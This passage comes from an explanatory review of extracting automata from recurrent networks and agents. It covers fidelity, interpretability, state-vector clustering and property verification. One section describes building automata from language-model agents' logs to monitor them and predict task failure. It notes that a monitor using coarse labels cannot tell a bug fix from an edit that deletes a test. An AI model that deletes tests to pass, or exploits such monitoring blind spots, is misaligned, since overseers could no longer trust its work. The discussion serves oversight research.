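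These tests measure a model's accuracy against the intended DFA, not an automaton's fidelity to the model. A low score shows that the model departs from the intended DFA, but it doesn't provide an automaton that describes the model better.

### Automata from the logs of agents

A language-model agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, editing them and running tests. Recording only the type of each step shrinks the alphabet from tens of thousands of tokens to a few dozen activities. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, August 2026), from the company Holistic AI and University College London, builds automata from such records.

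Their algorithm starts with a prefix tree and merges all states reached by the same activity. It then removes any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the state's only transition. The logs contain only accepted strings, because even the tasks that the agent failed are sequences that occurred, and nothing marks any sequence as impossible.

By Gold's theorem, no learner could identify every regular language from positive examples alone. This learner succeeds when the last symbol determines what can come next. For example, it would learn the language of strings without "bb" from enough examples, because the only restriction is that b can't follow b. But if the examples were strings with an even number of b's, it would return an automaton that accepts every string, because any symbol can follow any other in that language.

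The twelve public datasets had between 6 and 42 activities, and the automata had between 7 and 43 states. The construction creates one state for each activity and one for the start, so these sizes are not evidence that the agents behave simply. ALERGIA's results are more informative because it uses statistical tests to determine the number of states from the data. On seven of the datasets, its automata had between 15 and 149 states and could follow at least 99.9% of the steps in the logs.

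Cho and colleagues mainly measure fit by this percentage, called replay fitness. Their own automata also scored close to 100% on new logs. An automaton that allows every sequence would score 100% too, so they also tested the automata on sequences that no agent had produced. On the datasets they used, the automata rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of shuffled logs.

Cho and colleagues also built a single automaton from the logs of four language models on the same set of customer-service tasks. It could replay all four models' logs perfectly, which they take as evidence that the tools and tasks shape an agent's behaviour more than the choice of model. This evidence is weak, because an automaton built from all the logs would contain nearly every transition that any of the models made. Replay fitness also does not measure how often each model uses a transition.

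The automata may still be useful for monitoring. Cho and colleagues trained classifiers to use an agent's path through the states to predict whether it would fail its task. On the dataset with the best result, the classifier rated a randomly chosen failed run as more likely to fail than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time.

Any such automaton depends on how the user labels the steps. If an edit that fixes a bug and an edit that deletes a test have the same label, the automaton doesn't distinguish them. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to guide this labelling before learning automata that represent agents' strategies.

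## Is an extracted automaton an explanation of the network?

Researchers often present extracted automata as explanations. The premises of the argument are that the automaton agrees with the network, that people can understand the automaton, and that it shows how the network works. The last premise doesn't have to hold if someone only wants to predict the network's outputs, but it probably does if they want to repair the network.

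### Agreement can hide every error

Suppose a network screens sequences of commands and should accept exactly those without "bb". Besides a and b there is a third command, r, which rarely occurs. The network has a flaw and accepts every string that contains an r. Someone extracts the three-state "no bb" automaton, in which r has the same effect as a, and compares it with the network on 10,000 strings:

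| Test strings | Number | Network | Automaton | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| without r | 9,850 | rejects those with "bb" | rejects those with "bb" | 100% |
| with r, without "bb" | 50 | accepts | accepts | 100% |
| with r and "bb" | 100 | accepts | rejects | 0% |
| all | 10,000 | | | 99% |

The automaton has 99% fidelity, but it mispredicts the network's output on every string that the network misclassifies. Anyone who used it to find out how a forbidden sequence could pass the screen would wrongly conclude that no forbidden sequence could pass.

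Fidelity depends on which strings are tested. Reporting it separately for each class of strings would expose the flaw, but only if someone already suspected that r mattered. Examining the 100 disagreements is more useful, because each is a counterexample and a few are enough to show that they all contain an r.

Disagreement matters less to someone who plans to replace the network with the automaton. *Learning with Interpretable Structure* (2018) reports that its automata were "more trustable" than the networks they came from, and suggests using them instead where lives are at stake. In the example, the automaton would be safer because it lacks the network's flaw, but an explanation of the network ought to show that flaw. Umili and Capobianco avoid the conflict by training a model that becomes an automaton, but that doesn't help explain an existing network.

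### Can people understand an automaton?

Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of how well people understand automata extracted from neural networks. The closest evidence is from *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), which tested whether people could check rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always stay out of this area between steps 5 and 10".

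The 62 participants saw positions from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a specification for one team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, at least one would lose, or no plan could meet it. Each participant judged 30 cases drawn from a set of 60.

On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so a participant who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants did better than chance on the valid specifications but were usually wrong about those that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that many stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

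Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 who rated themselves most familiar with the subject were just as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed their formal specifications were interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than the papers' own authors.

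These results don't carry over directly to automata. Following one string through a small automaton is mechanical, and most people could probably learn it quickly. The participants had a harder task, because they had to reason about all possible plans, which is like deciding whether an automaton accepts any string containing "bb". In an earlier study of temporal logic, which Siu and colleagues reanalysed, trained participants judged single sequences and were right more often. But they too did worse when the sequence did not match the formula. A reader may therefore be able to follow every path they try in an automaton and still miss an important one, such as a path that accepts a string containing "bb".

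Most work on extraction uses an automaton's size as a proxy for how easy it is to understand. *AdaAX* (Hong, Segre and Wang, 2022) finds small sets of state vectors from patterns in the data and gradually merges them into states, rather than partitioning the state space in advance. Users can accept lower fidelity in return for a smaller automaton. Hong and colleagues report higher fidelity and much smaller automata than the methods they compared it with, on both artificial and real data.

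A smaller automaton is surely easier to read, but it can omit what the reader most needs to know. In the command example, the minimal DFA for the network's exact language has four states, the fourth for strings that contain an r. Removing that state lowers fidelity by one percentage point and hides the network's flaw.

An automaton's size alone can also be informative. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* treats an unexpectedly large DFA as a sign that the network failed to learn the intended generalisation. A user can notice the unexpected size without understanding any of the states.

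### One automaton, many mechanisms

A machine can check that a string contains no "bb" in many ways. One machine could store the last symbol and whether "bb" has occurred. Another could store the last symbol, count the occurrences of "bb", and accept if the count is zero. A third could read the whole string before comparing every symbol with its neighbour, as a transformer might.

All three machines have the same minimal DFA, so a learner can't distinguish them from their verdicts alone. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the machine. If we lower the second machine's count by one after it has read abba, it accepts the string. The DFA has no count, so we can't use it to predict the effect of that change.

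Critics can therefore object that an automaton only restates the behaviour that needs explaining. Suppose we want to know why the network trained on email addresses accepted a string without an @ sign. A faithful automaton would show that the string leads to an accepting state and which other strings lead there too, but not what in the weights or the training data caused the mistake.

Defenders have a good reply, at least for recurrent networks. If a network computes a regular language exactly, prefixes that lead to different states of the minimal DFA must have different state vectors, because the network accepts one and rejects the other after some continuation. So some function maps each reachable state vector to a state of the minimal DFA. Reading a symbol and then applying this function gives the same DFA state as applying the function and then following the DFA's transition for that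 symbol.

The minimal DFA therefore keeps exactly the information about a string that affects whether the network accepts its continuations. It also predicts whether the network will accept strings that nobody has tried. For someone who wants to know which differences between inputs affect the network's output, the DFA is an explanation.

The reply is weaker as a claim about mechanism, because the function exists for every recurrent network that computes the language, however it does so. The function might be extremely complicated, with vectors for different states scattered among one another. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks arrange their vectors in a simple way.

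### Do state vectors match the automaton's states?

In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks on about 500 regular languages whose minimal DFAs had up to 14 states. They ran each network and the minimal DFA on the same strings, then trained a classifier, which they call a decoder, to predict the DFA's state from the network's vector.

The decoders were often inaccurate, especially for larger DFAs. Nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones, which separate the states with flat boundaries. Accuracy improved when Michalenko and colleagues merged a few of the DFA's states into "superstates", choosing at each step the merge that raised accuracy most. Merging states this way worked better than merging them at random.

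Many of the merges made sense. In a language of simple email addresses, the first merge combined two states that both read any number of letters from a to d, but at different places in the address. In a language of dates, the merged states represented the same position in the string. Michalenko and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned an abstraction of the minimal DFA.

However, by the argument above, a network that really had the same vectors for two states of the minimal DFA would misclassify some string. Either these networks had not learned their languages exactly, or the decoders missed a difference between the vectors. The first explanation is plausible because each training set had only 1,000 strings. Even a decoder with far more parameters than it needed never fitted its training vectors perfectly, which also suggests that the vectors lacked the information.

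Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, found a closer match in networks with more training. They used 59 regular languages, with 50,000 training strings each, and trained each network until it made no mistakes on its validation strings for three consecutive passes. They analysed the 1,350 of 1,416 networks that were at least 80% accurate on a further test. For 91% of these, a linear classifier perfectly separated the hidden state vectors for different automaton states.

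That classifier learned from vectors labelled with the correct states, but someone extracting an unknown automaton doesn't have those labels. Muškardin and colleagues therefore also tried clustering the vectors, which doesn't need labels. They scored each clustering by its ambiguity, which is 0 if every cluster contains vectors for only one automaton state and 1 if every cluster contains all states in equal proportions. For an automaton with n states, k-means did well only with at least 4n clusters. With 8n clusters, its average ambiguity was 0.018 and 58% of the clusterings were perfect, but the worst had an ambiguity of 0.67.

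So the networks seem to use several groups of vectors for each state of the minimal DFA. This is not surprising, since the networks that Muškardin and colleagues built by hand to implement a given DFA had a separate cluster for each combination of a state and an input symbol. When a clustering was perfect, they could get the correct automaton by extracting one from the clusters and minimising it.

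Ambiguity fell as the networks became more accurate during training. That may explain much of the difference between the two studies, although they also used different kinds of networks. Muškardin and colleagues found that GRUs were the easiest to cluster and Elman networks with ReLU activation the hardest. They warn against relying on clustering alone in safety-critical applications.

The results support a limited claim about mechanism. In many small, well-trained networks, the automaton's state is easy to read from the vector. But neither study changed a vector to test whether the network then behaved as it would in another state. A classifier can use a difference between vectors that the network itself doesn't use, so being able to read the state is weaker evidence about the mechanism than being able to control it.

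### States that reflect the observer's choices

In 1994, John Kolen objected that the states found by an extraction method may reflect how the observer divides the state space rather than how the network works. Muškardin and colleagues attribute this problem to the information lost when continuous vectors are converted to discrete states.

A small machine shows how serious this can be. Its state is a number h that starts at 0, and its only input symbol is a. Each time it reads a, it adds 0.4 to h and drops any whole-number part. It accepts when h is below 0.1. The state cycles through 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6, so the machine accepts exactly the strings whose length is divisible by five.

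Now apply Omlin and Giles's method of equal cells, in which the first value to reach a cell determines its verdict and transitions:

| Number of cells | Extracted automaton | Lengths it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | one state | all |
| 3 | a cycle of three states | divisible by three |
| 4 | a cycle of three states | divisible by three |
| 5 | a cycle of five states | divisible by five |

With three cells, the values 0 and 0.2 share a cell, so the extracted automaton returns to its start state after three symbols. This period of three comes from how the observer divided the range, and nothing in the machine has that period.

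One defence is that extraction often gives the same result under different conditions. *Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from RNN* reports that k-means can stably extract DFAs from second-order networks, an early recurrent design, despite changes in several factors that might affect the result. This stability is reassuring but doesn't prove that the states are real, since three cells and four cells give the same wrong automaton in the table.

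A behavioural test is better, because running the machine on aaa immediately shows that it rejects a string the three-state automaton accepts. But even perfect fidelity would be evidence only that the automaton accepts and rejects the same strings as the network, not that its cells correspond to natural units of the network. Muškardin and colleagues report an extreme example. A method called mean shift gave nearly perfect clusterings, but in some cases it divided about 2,500 vectors into as many as 1,500 clusters, which left little chance for vectors from different states to share a cluster.

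Kolen's objection is much weaker against black-box methods, because they never divide the network's state space. L* separates two prefixes only when the network's outputs show that they differ, so it may miss states but won't add distinctions that the network doesn't make. The same is true of Weiss and colleagues' method, which partitions the state space only to guide the search for counterexamples.

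Users of black-box methods still affect the result by choosing the alphabet, the test strings and, for networks that output probabilities, how large a difference to ignore.

### Uses that don't need a human reader

An automaton can help someone test a network even if nobody understands the automaton. For example, Weiss and colleagues found misclassified email addresses even though their final automaton was useless as a description of the network.

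Software engineers often use inferred models in this way. *Beyond Pass/Fail* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025) reviews 52 papers on learning-based testing, in which a program infers a model of the software, chooses new tests with it, and uses the results to improve the model.

*Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to a property that the user supplies as a DFA for the strings the network may accept. It uses black-box checking, described earlier, with random strings in place of the W-method. Once a hypothesis satisfies the property, the program tests random strings for one that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. If it finds none, it reports that the property holds.

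As in black-box checking, a reported error is always real. A report that the property holds means only that, with probability at least 1 − γ, less than a fraction ε of random strings are both forbidden and accepted by the network. The user chooses ε and γ.

This conclusion can be correct even if the hypothesis isn't faithful. Suppose the property is that the network never accepts a string containing "bb", and the network accepts only strings that are shorter than ten symbols and don't contain "bb". The three-state automaton that accepts every string without "bb" is wrong about infinitely many longer strings, which it accepts and the network rejects. But it accepts everything the network accepts and nothing the property forbids, which is enough to establish the property.

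Random testing alone gives the same kind of guarantee when it finds no violation. The automaton's advantage lies in finding errors. In an earlier version of the work, *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared three methods on 30 LSTMs trained on random DFAs. They checked 138 properties, with a limit of ten minutes for each:

| Method | Properties with an error found | Average time | Average length of error | Average membership queries |
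|---|---|---|---|---|
| random strings only | 122 | 92 seconds | 111 symbols | 286,063 |
| extract an automaton, then check it | 30 | 444 seconds | 7 symbols | 3,701,916 |
| check every hypothesis | 109 | 21 seconds | 11 symbols | 28,318 |

Checking every hypothesis was faster than random testing and found much shorter errors, but it missed errors in 13 more cases. Extracting a full automaton first was the worst method by far. Its final automata averaged 319 states, compared with 26 when the program checked each hypothesis.

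Short errors are easier to learn from, and the automaton sometimes shows that they belong to a larger pattern. In one case, a network wrongly accepted abcee, and the symbols abce formed a loop in the hypothesis. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting string. They call this pattern a faulty flow. A random test could have found one of these strings, but it would not have revealed the loop. The researchers' program searched for such loops in all 109 cases, and in 81 it found at least one that produced more than 20 errors.

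They also trained seven networks to recognise chains of contact between people, using records from places such as a hospital, a school and a conference. The networks averaged about 99% accuracy on their test data. The property required that any two adjacent people in a chain had met at some time. For every network, the program found a two-person chain that the network accepted even though the two people had never met. Each search took little more than a second at most, and each hypothesis had only two states.

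A two-state automaton was enough to find real mistakes in those networks, though it does not explain them. However, the valid chains in the training data had lengths between 5 and 15, so some of the mistakes may have come from testing the networks on unusually short strings.

The same method can test whether small changes to an input alter the network's classification. If the user starts with a regular set of strings, the strings within a fixed number of edits of that set also form a regular language, so a DFA can describe them. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) tests robustness without an automaton. It calculates ranges for the network's internal values when the input changes slightly. These ranges can become too wide as errors build up from step to step, so the method splits the ones that matter most and analyses each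 part separately. A successful proof covers every input within the chosen limits, whereas random testing can miss exceptions. But the proof applies only near a particular input, while a DFA can describe a property of strings of any length.

Extracted automata can also help compare two networks, such as an old version and its replacement. An algorithm can efficiently find a shortest string on which their automata disagree, and running both networks on that string shows whether they disagree too. Even if the automata are identical, the networks may differ on strings that neither extraction explored.
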